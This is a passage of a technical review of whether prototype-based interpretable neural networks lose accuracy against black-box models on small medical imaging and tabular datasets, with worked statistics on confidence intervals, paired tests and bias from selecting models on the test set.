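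Two details weaken this result. ProtoPNet used a different backbone, VGG-19, so the gap combines the effects of the prototypes and the backbone. Also, about two thirds of the images are malignant, which favours a model that tends to predict malignancy. ResNet-18 correctly classified 93.6 per cent of the malignant images but only 68.2 per cent of the benign ones, while ProtoPNet correctly classified 83.4 and 76.8 per cent. If both classes count equally, ResNet-18 averages 80.9 per cent and ProtoPNet 80.1, a gap of 0.8 percentage points.

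### Prototype collapse

Choukali and colleagues gave ProtoPNet ten prototypes per class on one BreakHis split and found that only two in each class were distinct. Researchers call this prototype collapse, where several prototypes of a class end up on the same training patch or on patches that look alike.

Flores-Araiza, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Prototypical Parts Abstraction for Case-Based Reasoning Explanations*, studied collapse in a model that recognises six types of kidney stone. The team filmed extracted stone fragments inside a tube coloured like the ureter to imitate the view through a ureteroscope, a thin camera that surgeons pass into the urinary tract. This gave 409 images, which they cut into 12,000 square patches, 2,000 for each type. They used 9,600 patches for training and 2,400 for testing.

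Collapse can happen because nothing in ProtoPNet's loss keeps prototypes of the same class apart. The cluster term requires only that each training image be close to one prototype of its class, and the separation term applies only to prototypes of other classes.

Suppose one type of stone has two equally common textures, whose features lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and the class has two prototypes, both at 0. The cluster term, which is the average squared distance to the nearest prototype, is then (0 + 100)/2 = 50. Training can reduce it to zero by moving one prototype to 10, which makes the two prototypes different. It can also reach zero by adjusting the backbone until both textures have features at 0, and cross-entropy is no worse as long as the other stone types lie elsewhere. In that case, projection replaces both prototypes with the same patch. Their similarities are then always equal,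 so the final layer works as if it had one prototype with their combined weight.

Flores-Araiza and colleagues associate collapse with datasets that have few samples, but the number of classes seems to matter at least as much. Choukali and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on subsets of the bird benchmark with 2, 10 and 50 species. With two species, each class had only two distinct prototypes, both on irrelevant parts of the picture such as the background. With 50 species, all prototypes were distinct and most were relevant. Their explanation is that a model can separate two classes by one easy difference, which may have nothing to do with the birds, but must find more differences to separate 50.

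The bird subsets with fewer species also had fewer images in total, so that experiment cannot separate the two causes. In *This actually looks like that*, Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues trained a model on about 28,000 retinal scans in two classes, healthy and diseased, and still noticed redundant prototypes, often from the same training image. A large dataset evidently doesn't prevent collapse when there are only two classes, as in much of medical diagnosis.

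Flores-Araiza and colleagues counter collapse with a new loss term, based on a score that multiplies three factors for each training image. The first is high when the classes form compact clusters far from one another, the second increases with variety within a cluster, and the third is high when a patch has many prototypes of its own class nearby and few of other classes. The loss term is the negative logarithm of the average score. In their preferred model, it replaces the cluster and separation terms, and the prototypes of a class show visibly different textures.

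Preventing prototype collapse did little for accuracy. With a ResNet50 backbone and three prototypes per class, the original ProtoPNet loss gave 86.7 per cent (1.4), and the new loss gave 90.4 (0.6). But plain cross-entropy, with no term for the prototypes, gave 89.7 (2.1), even though its prototypes collapsed as badly as ProtoPNet's. Most of the improvement seems to come from dropping the cluster and separation terms. Accuracy also didn't vary systematically with the number of prototypes, from 1 to 100 per class. Choukali and colleagues similarly found an accuracy of about 85 per cent with one, two or ten prototypes per class, though they used only a single split.

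Prototype collapse therefore damages a model's explanations more than its predictions. It also weakens the argument that prototype models overfit small datasets because they have so many weights. A model with 400 prototypes that are mostly copies of one another makes far fewer than 400 distinct comparisons.

The kidney-stone study also trained the three backbones as black boxes, and whether the prototype model was more accurate depends on which one is the baseline. With three prototypes per class, the original ProtoPNet was 0.7 points better than plain VGG16 and 3.3 points better than plain ResNet50, but 4.5 points worse than plain DenseNet201. The best model with the new loss was 7.0 points better than its own ResNet50 baseline. Flores-Araiza and colleagues also stress that it beat the best earlier black box for kidney stones by 4.7 points. However, it beat their own plain DenseNet201, which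 reached 89.7 per cent, by only 0.7 points. When they used the new loss with DenseNet201, again with three prototypes per class, accuracy was lower than the plain version's, at 87.0 per cent.

All these scores may be too high. Flores-Araiza and colleagues describe the split as a share of the patches and don't say whether they kept patches from the same image together. The 2,000 patches of weddellite, a stone type, come from only 25 images, an average of 80 per image. A random split would put patches from almost every image in both the training and test sets, which could favour the prototype models.

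### Pseudo-classes

If ProtoPNet works better with many classes, adding artificial classes might help with a two-class problem. Choukali and colleagues built a pseudo-class network for BreakHis based on this idea. The network needs no labels beyond benign and malignant.

The method first trains an ordinary ResNet-18 to separate benign from malignant images and records the features it computes for each training image. The K-means algorithm then sorts the images of each class into K groups with similar features. Each group becomes its own class, so with K = 2 the labels are benign 1, benign 2, malignant 1 and malignant 2. A standard ProtoPNet learns to tell these classes apart. At test time, the system converts the predicted label back to its original class, so confusing malignant 1 with malignant 2 does not count as an error.

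After the relabelling, the separation term pushes the patches of a malignant 1 image away from the prototypes of malignant 2 as well as from the benign ones. The loss therefore rises if the malignant prototypes all converge to one point, and a single easy difference between benign and malignant images is no longer enough to solve the task.

The network averaged 88.3 per cent (4.6) with two groups (K = 2), 86.6 (5.5) with four and 84.2 (4.2) with eight. These averages are about 3 to 7 points above ProtoPNet's 80.9, though Choukali and colleagues give the improvement as 4 to 8 per cent. Compared with the black-box ResNet-18, the network scored 3.4 points higher with two groups, 1.7 higher with four and 0.7 lower with eight.

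Scarce data may explain why accuracy fell as the number of groups rose. Each split has about 320 to 360 benign training images before augmentation. With eight groups, each has 40 to 45 of these images on average, and projection can search only the images in a prototype's own group. Accuracy on benign images fell from 83.2 per cent with two groups to 74.6 per cent with eight, below ProtoPNet's 76.8 per cent.

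The explanations also improved. Three pathologists rated the medical relevance of each prototype from 0 to 3, and the average rose from 59 per cent of the maximum for ProtoPNet to 73 per cent with two groups. The comparison with the black box is less reliable, because the pseudo-class network used VGG-19 and its groups came from the features of a black box, ResNet-18. The choice of K = 2 as the best setting was also based on the same test images that produced its score.

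### Alzheimer's disease on brain scans

Much of the case that ProtoPNet loses accuracy on medical images comes from one early study, *Using ProtoPNet for Interpretable Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (Mohammadjafari, Cevik and colleagues, 2021). *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of more than 200 papers, cites this study when it reports a drop in performance for ProtoPNet in classifying Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans.

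Other papers describe little or no loss of accuracy. According to Carloni and colleagues, Mohammadjafari and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on two public datasets and reached an accuracy of 0.91, which was comparable to or marginally worse than the best black boxes. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review, lists the study as an application of ProtoPNet with a DenseNet121 backbone, and says of ProtoPNet in general that its interpretability does not reduce performance. Carloni and colleagues quote no score for the black boxes, so the table below omits the study.

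De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024), in *PIPNet3D*, made a more informative comparison on the same disease. They extended PIP-Net to three-dimensional scans and trained it to separate 243 scans of people with Alzheimer's from 307 scans of people with normal cognition. They used five folds and kept each patient's scans in one fold. Each round used about 352 scans for training and 110 for testing, with the rest for validation. The baselines had the same backbones and augmentation as PIPNet3D.

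The score was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of patients the model detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). With a ResNet-18 backbone, PIPNet3D scored 82 per cent (2) and the black box 80 (6). With ConvNeXt, PIPNet3D scored 69 (3) and the black box 61 (7). Neither difference was significant in paired t-tests, but a t-test on five folds has little power to detect a difference.

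The eight-point gain with ConvNeXt is weak evidence, because the black box had barely learned the task. It detected 56 per cent of patients on average, with a standard deviation of 24 points, and chance performance is a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent. The ResNet-18 result is better evidence. With that network, PIPNet3D correctly classified 88 per cent of healthy people, compared with 78 per cent for the black box, but detected only 76 per cent of patients, compared with 82 per cent. A clinic that mainly wants to avoid missed cases might prefer the black box.

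De Santi and colleagues reused the settings of the original PIP-Net and changed only the batch size, so careful tuning of the prototype model cannot explain the result. The trained models kept only 4 to 11 of 512 possible prototypes. The researchers then removed the prototypes whose patterns two radiologists found medically incoherent, and balanced accuracy stayed at 82 per cent.

### Patient records

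Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025) adapt the design from images to tables of test results in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*. Their model, MEDIC, sorts each measurement into one of three ranges whose limits it learns. It then forms parts, each a selection of a few ranges and yes-or-no findings. A small network turns each part into a vector, which the model compares with its prototypes. At the end of training, each prototype becomes the nearest part of a real patient's record. For example, one prototype from the cirrhosis data combines a bilirubin level between 0.79 and 3.43 with no enlarged liver and no spider-like blood vessels on the skin.

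The three datasets are among the smallest in this literature, with 158 patients for chronic kidney disease, 312 for cirrhosis and 768 for diabetes. The score is the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity (g-mean), which is low whenever either is low. The closest black-box baseline is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network for tabular data. All models had 100 rounds of automatic tuning with five-fold cross-validation.

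MEDIC scored 68.9 on cirrhosis against 67.7 for the MLP, and 73.7 on diabetes against 73.8. MEDIC, the MLP and a random forest all scored 100 on kidney disease, so that dataset is too easy to separate the models. MEDIC beat XGBoost, a strong black-box method that combines many decision trees, by 0.5 points on cirrhosis and trailed it by 0.9 points on diabetes. Karolczak and Stefanowski don't report how much the scores varied or describe a test set separate from the folds, so differences of this size show only that the models are close.

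MEDIC also learns duplicate prototypes. The best model had only 14 distinct prototypes out of a possible 52 on cirrhosis, and 8 out of 44 on diabetes. Duplication is a defect in the kidney-stone work, but Karolczak and Stefanowski count it as an advantage in MEDIC because the model reuses a prototype instead of fitting noise when it finds no further pattern.

Good accuracy on a small tabular dataset does not guarantee that a model's comparisons make sense to a doctor. In the paper's example explanation, MEDIC gives a cirrhosis patient a similarity of 0.846 to a prototype that requires very high cholesterol, high copper, no enlarged liver and no spider-like blood vessels. The patient meets only the last of these four conditions.

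### Fractures and skin lesions

*Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, 2023) used larger datasets, with 7,548 to 36,808 training images. PIP-Net detected hip fractures with 94.0 per cent accuracy and ankle fractures with 77.3 per cent, but hip fractures may simply be easier to recognise. Neither task had a black-box baseline, so these scores don't show whether PIP-Net is less accurate than a black-box model.

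Nauta and colleagues trained PIP-Net on 19,190 images of skin lesions and compared it with a black box whose scores they took from another paper. They call PIP-Net's sensitivity of 97.7 per cent and specificity of 67.0 per cent comparable to the black box's 90 and 75. Their table, unusually, uses sensitivity for the class without disease, so PIP-Net recognised 97.7 per cent of the benign lesions but only 67.0 per cent of the malignant ones. The black box recognised more of the malignant lesions, either 75 or 90 per cent, depending on which class its sensitivity refers to. The models have almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), at 82.4 per cent for PIP-Net and 82.5 for the black box, but they make different mistakes.

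### The results side by side

The table is ordered by the number of original training images or patients, excluding augmented copies. The kidney stone dataset therefore counts as 409 images, the source of all 9,600 training patches. Scores are in per cent, with standard deviations across folds or training runs where the studies report them. A negative gap favours the prototype model, and a gap of less than one point in either direction counts as a tie.

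| Task and score | Training examples | Test examples | Prototype model | Black-box baseline | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease records, g-mean | 126 | 32 | MEDIC: 100.0 | MLP: 100.0 | 0.0 | Tie |
| Cirrhosis records, g-mean | 250 | 62 | MEDIC: 68.9 | MLP: 67.7 | −1.2 | Gain |
| Alzheimer's MRI, balanced accuracy | 352 | 110 | PIPNet3D, ResNet-18: 82 ± 2 | ResNet-18: 80 ± 6 | −2 | Gain |
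| Alzheimer's MRI, balanced accuracy | 352 | 110 | PIPNet3D, ConvNeXt: 69 ± 3 | ConvNeXt: 61 ± 7 | −8 | Gain |
| Kidney stones, accuracy | 409 images (9,600 patches) | 2,400 patches | ProtoPNet, VGG16: 82.2 ± 3.3 | VGG16: 81.5 ± 2.7 | −0.7 | Tie |
| Kidney stones, accuracy | 409 images (9,600 patches) | 2,400 patches | ProtoPNet, ResNet50: 86.7 ± 1.4 | ResNet50: 83.4 ± 5.3 | −3.3 | Gain |
| Kidney stones, accuracy | 409 images (9,600 patches) | 2,400 patches | ProtoPNet, DenseNet201: 85.2 ± 1.5 | DenseNet201: 89.7 ± 3.6 | 4.5 | Loss |
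| Kidney stones, accuracy | 409 images (9,600 patches) | 2,400 patches | New loss, ResNet50: 90.4 ± 0.6 | ResNet50: 83.4 ± 5.3 | −7.0 | Gain |
| Diabetes records, g-mean | 614 | 154 | MEDIC: 73.7 | MLP: 73.8 | 0.1 | Tie |
| Breast masses, accuracy in cross-validation | 844 | 210 | ProtoPNet, ResNet18: 76.3 ± 3.4 | ResNet18: 77.6 ± 2.6 | 1.3 | Loss |
| Breast masses, accuracy on the test set | 1,056 | 262 | ProtoPNet, ResNet18: 68.5 | ResNet18: 65.4 | −3.1 | Gain |
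| Breast tissue, accuracy | about 1,000–1,100 | about 420–470 | ProtoPNet, VGG-19: 80.9 ± 7.3 | ResNet-18: 84.9 ± 4.1 | 3.9 | Loss |
| Breast tissue, accuracy | about 1,000–1,100 | about 420–470 | Pseudo-classes (K = 2), VGG-19: 88.3 ± 4.6 | ResNet-18: 84.9 ± 4.1 | −3.4 | Gain |

The prototype model does better in seven of the thirteen rows, ties in three and does worse in three. The rows are not independent, since four cover the same kidney stones. Many of the gaps are also smaller than the spread of the scores.

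ProtoPNet has a weaker record than the newer designs, with two gains, one tie and three losses. Its gaps range from −3.3 to 4.5 points and average about 0.4. The newer designs, each tested in the paper that introduced it, have five gains, two ties and no losses. Some of them may be better, and there is a plausible reason why the pseudo-class network would be. But researchers can keep adjusting their own design until it matches the baseline, and a new interpretable model that loses five points is harder to publish. These studies are therefore not a random sample of results from training prototype models on small medical datasets. Hou and colleagues mention a concern that prototype models often underperform black boxes, and that concern would be hard to explain if published results were typical.

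The breast-mass study by Carloni and colleagues deserves more weight than its size suggests because they were not testing a model of their own design. They found a small loss of accuracy on one set of images and a small gain on another.

The largest gains also tend to occur where the baseline did badly. The eight-point gain on Alzheimer's scans is over a ConvNeXt that scored not far above chance, and the seven-point gain on kidney stones is over a ResNet50 that scored six points below DenseNet201. The gap in the table doesn't steadily widen or narrow as the training sets grow, but this is weak evidence about the effect of size because the task, metric and backbone also change from row to row.

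## Whether the reported differences are real

Eleven of the thirteen gaps in the table above are smaller than five points, and most of the test sets have fewer than 500 cases. A gap of that size may come from the prototype layer, but it may also come from the choice of test images, random variation in training, or an unfair advantage for one of the models.

### What 300 test images can show

Accuracy on a test set is an estimate of accuracy on all similar patients. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses how precise the estimate is. If researchers repeated the study many times with new test sets, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. For an accuracy p on n independent images, the simplest version, the Wald interval, is

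p ± 1.96 · √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

If a model classifies 70 per cent of 300 test images correctly, its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300), or 2.6 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 5.2 points either way, from about 65 to 75 per cent. If two such models are each tested on a separate set of 300 images, the squared standard errors add up, and the interval for the difference between them extends 7.3 points either way. A measured gap of 5 points would be consistent with a true gap anywhere from about −2 to 12 points.

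The width of a confidence interval typically shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of images, as André, Heitz and colleagues explain in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026). Halving the width therefore takes four times as many images, and an interval of one point either way would take about 8,000.

The Wald formula fails for perfect scores. MEDIC, the model for patient records, classified all the kidney disease patients correctly, about 32 in each test fold. For 32 out of 32, the formula gives an interval from 100 to 100 per cent, which wrongly implies no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which corrects this, runs from 89 to 100 per cent.

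### Testing both models on the same images

Two models usually classify the same test images, and they make many of the same mistakes because some images are hard for any model. A paired test takes this overlap into account.

| | Prototype model right | Prototype model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 186 | 30 | 216 |
| Baseline wrong | 15 | 69 | 84 |
| Total | 201 | 99 | 300 |

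The baseline is right on 72 per cent of the images and the prototype model on 67 per cent. On 255 images both models are right or both are wrong, so the gap depends entirely on the other 45. If only the baseline is right on b images and only the prototype model on c images, then

gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √[ b + c − (b − c)² / n ] / n

The gap is 5 points with a paired standard error of 2.2, which gives an interval from 0.7 to 9.3. Treating the same scores as if they came from separate samples would give an interval from −2.4 to 12.4, which includes zero. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for accuracy, gives a p-value of about 4 per cent, which is the probability that 45 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 15.

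A similar calculation can be done for the breast-mass test in Carloni's thesis, even without the individual predictions. ProtoPNet made about 20 more correct detections and about 12 more false alarms, so exactly one of the two models was right on at least 32 of the 262 images. The interval for the gap runs from −7.3 to 1.2 points if that number was exactly 32, and from −9.7 to 3.6 if it was 80. Both intervals include zero, so we can't tell from this test whether ProtoPNet gained or lost accuracy.

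In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis. Most papers don't publish how often their models were right on the same images, so they estimated this overlap by running five networks on 12 medical tasks. Two networks were both right on a median of 67 per cent of the images. From this figure, they calculated the probability that a paper's second-ranked method was really at least as good as its first-ranked one. For the invented table above, their formula gives a probability of about 1 per cent.

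For 86 per cent of the 43 classification papers with enough information, the probability was above 5 per cent, and for 58 per cent it was above 30 per cent. The conclusion held when Christodoulou and colleagues assumed more or less overlap. The median test set had 500 images, and the median difference between the two best methods was one point, or five images. They estimate that a one-point improvement needs a test set at least eight times as large. Only 13 per cent of the classification papers used a significance test to support their claims. Reporting is no better for segmentation, the task of outlining organs and lesions. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) found that only one of 221 segmentation papers from the same conference gave confidence intervals.

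Papers often claim that prototype models have accuracy comparable to a black box's, but many give too little evidence for this. A difference may fail to reach significance only because the test set is small. If the confidence interval for the accuracy gap extends seven points either way, a model that really loses five points would usually pass as comparable. A stricter approach is to choose the largest acceptable loss in advance, say three points, and to claim comparable accuracy only if the whole interval for the loss lies below that limit.

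### Several images from one patient

All these formulas assume independent test images. Two images of the same tumour are not independent, because a model that misjudges one will often misjudge the other. If each patient contributes m images and the results within a patient have correlation ρ, the images are worth only

n / [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

independent ones. The BreakHis tissue images come from 82 patients, with about 19 images each after the pathologists' corrections. Suppose that a test set has 450 of these images and that ρ is 0.2, an invented but moderate value. The test set is then worth about 98 independent images. For an accuracy of 85 per cent, the interval widens from 3.3 to 7.1 points either way.

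A bootstrap by patient avoids having to estimate ρ. The researcher draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many patients as the original, and includes all of a patient's images each time that patient is drawn. The researcher then calculates the gap between the models on this sample and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of these gaps form the interval. The method keeps the pairing between the models and also works for AUC and F1.

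However, no method gives reliable confidence intervals on a very small test set. André and colleagues studied 24 medical imaging tasks and found that reliable intervals need from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the metric and other details of the study. Scores averaged over classes need more cases than pooled scores, which is a problem for datasets with rare diagnoses.

### Variation between training runs

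The intervals so far describe two specific trained models. André and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a trained model from uncertainty about the whole learning procedure, whose results also depend on the training images, the hyperparameters and the random seed (the number that fixes a network's random choices in training). Whether prototypes reduce accuracy is a question about the procedure, since a hospital would train its own model.

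Suppose each design's accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of two points. The gap between one run of each then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so random variation in training alone could produce a gap of up to about 5.5 points in either direction. Averaging five runs of each design lowers that limit to about 2.5 points but doesn't reduce the error from a small test set.

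The standard deviation across cross-validation folds is a poor substitute because it mixes error from training with error from the choice of validation images. In Carloni's experiment, this standard deviation was 3.4 points for ProtoPNet and 2.6 for ResNet18. Each fold had about 210 validation images, and at an accuracy of 77 per cent, the choice of images alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The spread is therefore little guide to how stable either model's training was. The folds are also not independent, since any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their images. Christodoulou and colleagues consider the standard deviation across folds a biased estimator and unsuitable for statistical tests.

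### The test set in ProtoPNet's code

Random errors make a gap uncertain without favouring either model, but a flaw in ProtoPNet's original code favours ProtoPNet. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) found that the code had no validation set, the separate group of images researchers normally use to choose between versions of a model. Instead, the training loop measured accuracy on the test set, stored the result with each saved model and logged a message when accuracy exceeded 70 per cent. Test accuracy also influenced when training stopped.

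Other researchers then built on this code. Carmichael and colleagues found no validation set in the released code of any ProtoPNet extension for image classification that they checked, including ProtoTree, ProtoPool and TesNet. Some other models had no code to inspect. The team also came close to ProtoPNet's published accuracies using the released code and instructions, but could not reproduce them. These findings apply to code for benchmarks such as bird and car images, and medical teams may have kept validation and test images separate, as Carloni did.

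Choosing a model by its test accuracy raises its reported score, because the choice favours versions that happen to suit the test images. If researchers choose only ProtoPNet this way, the accuracy gap between it and the baseline looks smaller than it is. If they choose both models this way, the errors partly cancel, but ProtoPNet's score probably still rises more, since it has more settings to try and its code saves versions both before and after projection.

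The bias is likely to be larger on small datasets. If ten saved versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 70 per cent, their measured accuracies on 300 test images vary with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The best of ten independent results is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen version would score about 74 per cent. On 5,800 images, about the size of the bird test set, it would score about 71 per cent. Versions from the same training run make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the chosen version's score is above its true accuracy by about two points on the small test set and half a point on the large one. An error of two points is enough to make a true gap of three points between models appear to be only one point.

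In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) measured how much choosing a model by its test accuracy raises the reported accuracy on the bird benchmark. They trained many prototype models with each of six backbones, then compared the model with the best test accuracy to the one with the best validation accuracy. Choosing by test accuracy added 0.2 to 2.1 points. No such measurement seems to exist for a small medical dataset.

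The remedy is also harder to apply when data is scarce, since holding out a tenth of 300 training images leaves only 30 for validation. Cross-validation within the training data makes better use of the images. More recent prototype research does use validation data. For example, *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) selected its ProtoPNets by their validation accuracy after projection, which matters because projection can change the score.

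### Unequal tuning and other advantages

Willard and colleagues also investigated whether newer prototype models are more accurate because of better design or better tuning. They ran an automatic search for the best settings of each ProtoPNet variant, using 12 days of computing time per variant, spread over four processors. With this tuning and an angle-based similarity measure, the original ProtoPNet design matched or exceeded the best published prototype models on two of six backbones and was competitive on the others. Deformable prototypes, a more elaborate design whose parts can shift position, made little difference. Willard and colleagues conclude that researchers may have credited new methods with improvements that came from tuning.

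Unequal tuning can distort the reported accuracy gap in either direction. If a team carefully tunes its new prototype model but runs the black box with standard settings, the gap will look too small. If the same team also compares against an ordinary ProtoPNet without tuning it, the gap for ProtoPNet will look too large. Both effects could help explain why the newer designs do better than ProtoPNet in the medical table.

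Even giving both kinds of model the same number of tuning attempts may not be fair. Willard and colleagues varied nine settings for their basic prototype models, including the number of prototypes per class and the weights of the cluster and separation terms. An ordinary classifier has none of these, so 30 attempts cover its possible settings more thoroughly. Equal computing time is a reasonable compromise, especially if researchers also report how the best validation score improved during the search. If the gap is still shrinking when the time runs out, it is partly due to the difficulty of tuning.

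Backbones and pretraining can matter more than the prototype layer. Five of the six backbones that Willard and colleagues used were pretrained on ImageNet, and the sixth on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The best model with the iNaturalist backbone reached 86.4 per cent accuracy on the birds, and no model with an ImageNet backbone exceeded 80.7 per cent when selected on validation data. The backbones also differ in architecture, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. Image preparation further complicates comparisons, because some bird studies crop each photograph to a hand-drawn box around the bird and others use the whole photograph.

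Augmentation can leak test images into training if it is done before the dataset is split. ProtoPNet's original procedure makes 30 altered copies of each training image. If a team made the copies first and then divided all the files at random, almost every test file would have a rotated or skewed version of itself in the training set. Both models would score too high, and projection could turn a copy of a test image into a prototype. It is safer to split by patient first and then augment only the training set. It is also safer to cut images into patches after the split and to compute normalisation statistics from the training set alone.

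### Three prototype models under one setup

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) removed many of these differences by training ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net under common conditions. ProtoPool resembles ProtoPNet but lets classes share prototypes. All three models had a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained on ImageNet and a 7 by 7 grid of features. Schlinge and colleagues set aside 30 per cent of each dataset for testing, divided the rest into four folds for training and validation, and allowed 50 tuning trials per dataset.

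On the bird benchmark, PIP-Net reached 74.0 per cent accuracy (0.6), ProtoPNet 70.2 (1.3) and ProtoPool 67.3 (0.2), with standard deviations over four runs in brackets. On the car benchmark, PIP-Net scored 85.8, ProtoPNet 82.6 and ProtoPool 83.3. ProtoPool therefore scored higher than ProtoPNet on cars, but by less than the spread of ProtoPNet's runs. Schlinge and colleagues report that on these two benchmarks ProtoPNet and ProtoPool scored 5 to 10 per cent below the results in their original publications, and PIP-Net 8 per cent below.

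The drop does not measure how much the original scores were inflated. Schlinge and colleagues say that their setup departs from the best training procedure for each model and that they expected lower accuracy. They wanted to see whether the models remain interpretable under suboptimal conditions. They attribute the lower scores of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool mostly to prototypes with 128 numbers instead of 256 and to their handling of unequal class sizes. They attribute PIP-Net's lower scores mainly to a grid coarser than the original's 28 by 28 positions. They also kept the loss weights from the original papers, although ProtoPNet is sensitive to its settings.

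Two other explanations, less training data and selection on the test set, can account for little of the drop. Schlinge and colleagues trained on slightly more of the images (52.5 per cent) than the original studies did (50 per cent). Selection on the test set may have contributed, but Willard and colleagues measured an effect of at most 2.1 points.

The re-evaluation has no black-box baseline, so it does not measure an accuracy gap. But it shows that reasonable choices about resolution and prototype size can change a score by more than most of the gaps in the medical table. Using a common setup does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the shared grid removed a feature of PIP-Net's original configuration but left ProtoPNet's grid unchanged.

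### A protocol for measuring the gap

In their November 2026 survey of prototype learning in medical imaging, Le and colleagues recommend comparing every new prototype model against the same backbone without the prototype layer. Both models should have the same pretraining, data splits and training budget, so that the comparison isolates the effect of the prototypes. Researchers should change one design choice at a time and report how much the results vary across seeds or folds.

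To find out how the gap changes with the amount of data, researchers can apply this rule to subsets of one large dataset. Suppose that it contains 3,000 patients with two images each. A full protocol could then look like this:

1. Set aside 1,000 patients as a fixed test set, and don't use it until every model is final.
2. Put the other 2,000 patients in random order and take the first 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 as training sets, keeping the share of each diagnosis roughly constant. Each set contains all the smaller ones, so the gap cannot change merely because one set happened to have easier patients than another.
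3. At each size, tune both models again with equal computing time. Use cross-validation within that training set, with all images of a patient in the same fold. Extra validation images from outside would give the models information that a hospital with 100 patients doesn't have.
4. Treat the number of prototypes as one of the settings to tune, since ten per class may be too many for a class of 15 images. Select prototype models by their score after projection.
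5. Train the selected models with several seeds. Then repeat the procedure from step 2 with new random orders, perhaps ten in all.
6. Calculate the gap for every order and seed on the same test images, and give the average gap at each size with a confidence interval.

The interval has to account for variation in both the training sets and the test patients. A bootstrap can do this by resampling the ten random orders and the 1,000 test patients together. As a rough illustration, suppose that the gap at 100 patients, averaged over seeds, varies between orders with a standard deviation of four points. Ten orders then give a standard error of 1.3 points. If exactly one of the two models is right on 15 per cent of the test images, and the two images per patient are moderately correlated, the test set adds a standard error of about 1.1 points. The combined interval is about 3.2 points either way.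 More random orders would narrow it, but not below 2.1 points either way, because the uncertainty from the test set would remain.

To test whether the gap closes, researchers should subtract the gap at 1,600 patients from the gap at 100 within each random order, and compute an interval for the difference. A positive difference means the prototype model catches up as data is added. Part of the error cancels because both gaps come from the same test images, so this test is more sensitive than checking whether two separate intervals overlap.

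The interval is too narrow for the largest training sets. Any two sets of 1,600 patients drawn from the same 2,000 share at least 1,200, so the results vary less between orders than they would with new patients. The protocol also takes a lot of computation. Five sizes, ten orders and two models require 100 separate tuning searches, and with 30 trials each and five-fold cross-validation, that makes 15,000 training runs. Tuning on only two of the orders and reusing the settings for the rest would cut this to 3,000, but would give both models some information from patients outside their training sets.

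## Whether the gap closes as datasets grow

Researchers can test whether the accuracy gap shrinks as data grows by comparing the gaps on datasets of different sizes, or by training on smaller and smaller parts of one dataset and measuring the gap each time. Comparing different datasets takes little work because the scores are often already published. But the task then changes along with the size, so the protocol for measuring the gap uses parts of one dataset. Most of the evidence on prototype models comes from comparing different datasets.

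### Three mammography datasets

The mammography study by Pathak and colleagues covers three datasets of different sizes. All three prototype models used a ConvNeXt backbone, so the plain ConvNeXt is the right baseline. The table shows each model's AUC in points, with its standard deviation over three training runs and the gap to ConvNeXt in brackets.

| Dataset | Training images | Classes | ConvNeXt | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
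|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBIS-DDSM | 2,458 | 2 | 80 ± 2 | 77 ± 1 (3) | 79 ± 1 (1) | 75 ± 2 (5) |
| CMMD | 3,200 | 2 | 84 ± 1 | 83 ± 1 (1) | 86 ± 2 (−2) | 81 ± 1 (3) |
| VinDr-Mammo | 16,000 | 5 | 83 ± 0 | 79 ± 1 (4) | 81 ± 0 (2) | 78 ± 1 (5) |

For all three models, the gap narrows by two or three points from CBIS-DDSM to CMMD, then widens on VinDr-Mammo. If ProtoPNet's gap shrank in proportion to 1/√n, it would fall from 3 points on CBIS-DDSM to 2.6 on CMMD and 1.2 on VinDr-Mammo. The measured gaps were 1 point on CMMD and 4 on VinDr-Mammo.

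BRAIxProtoPNet++ appears to trail the black box on CBIS-DDSM, the smallest dataset, and beat it on CMMD, the second smallest. Size can hardly be the reason, since CMMD has only 30 per cent more training images, which would reduce a gap by an eighth under the 1/√n rule. Tuning is a better explanation. Pathak and colleagues chose the hyperparameters on CMMD, and on CBIS-DDSM only when needed, then used them for all three datasets. The gaps are smallest on CMMD, which received the most tuning. They tuned the black boxes the same way, but a prototype model has more settings that can fail to transfer to another dataset.

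Random variation could also explain much of the change. BRAIxProtoPNet++ leads by two points on CMMD, but with three runs of each model, that lead has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The paper also reports ProtoPNet's CMMD score as 83 in its table and 84 in its text, and a score of 84 would close the gap.

VinDr-Mammo is much larger than CBIS-DDSM, but its task has five grades of suspicion instead of two classes. Its extra images also add less new information than their number suggests. It has 6.5 times as many training images but only about three times as many cases, since its 16,000 images come from 4,000 examinations and the CBIS-DDSM training set covers roughly 1,240 people.

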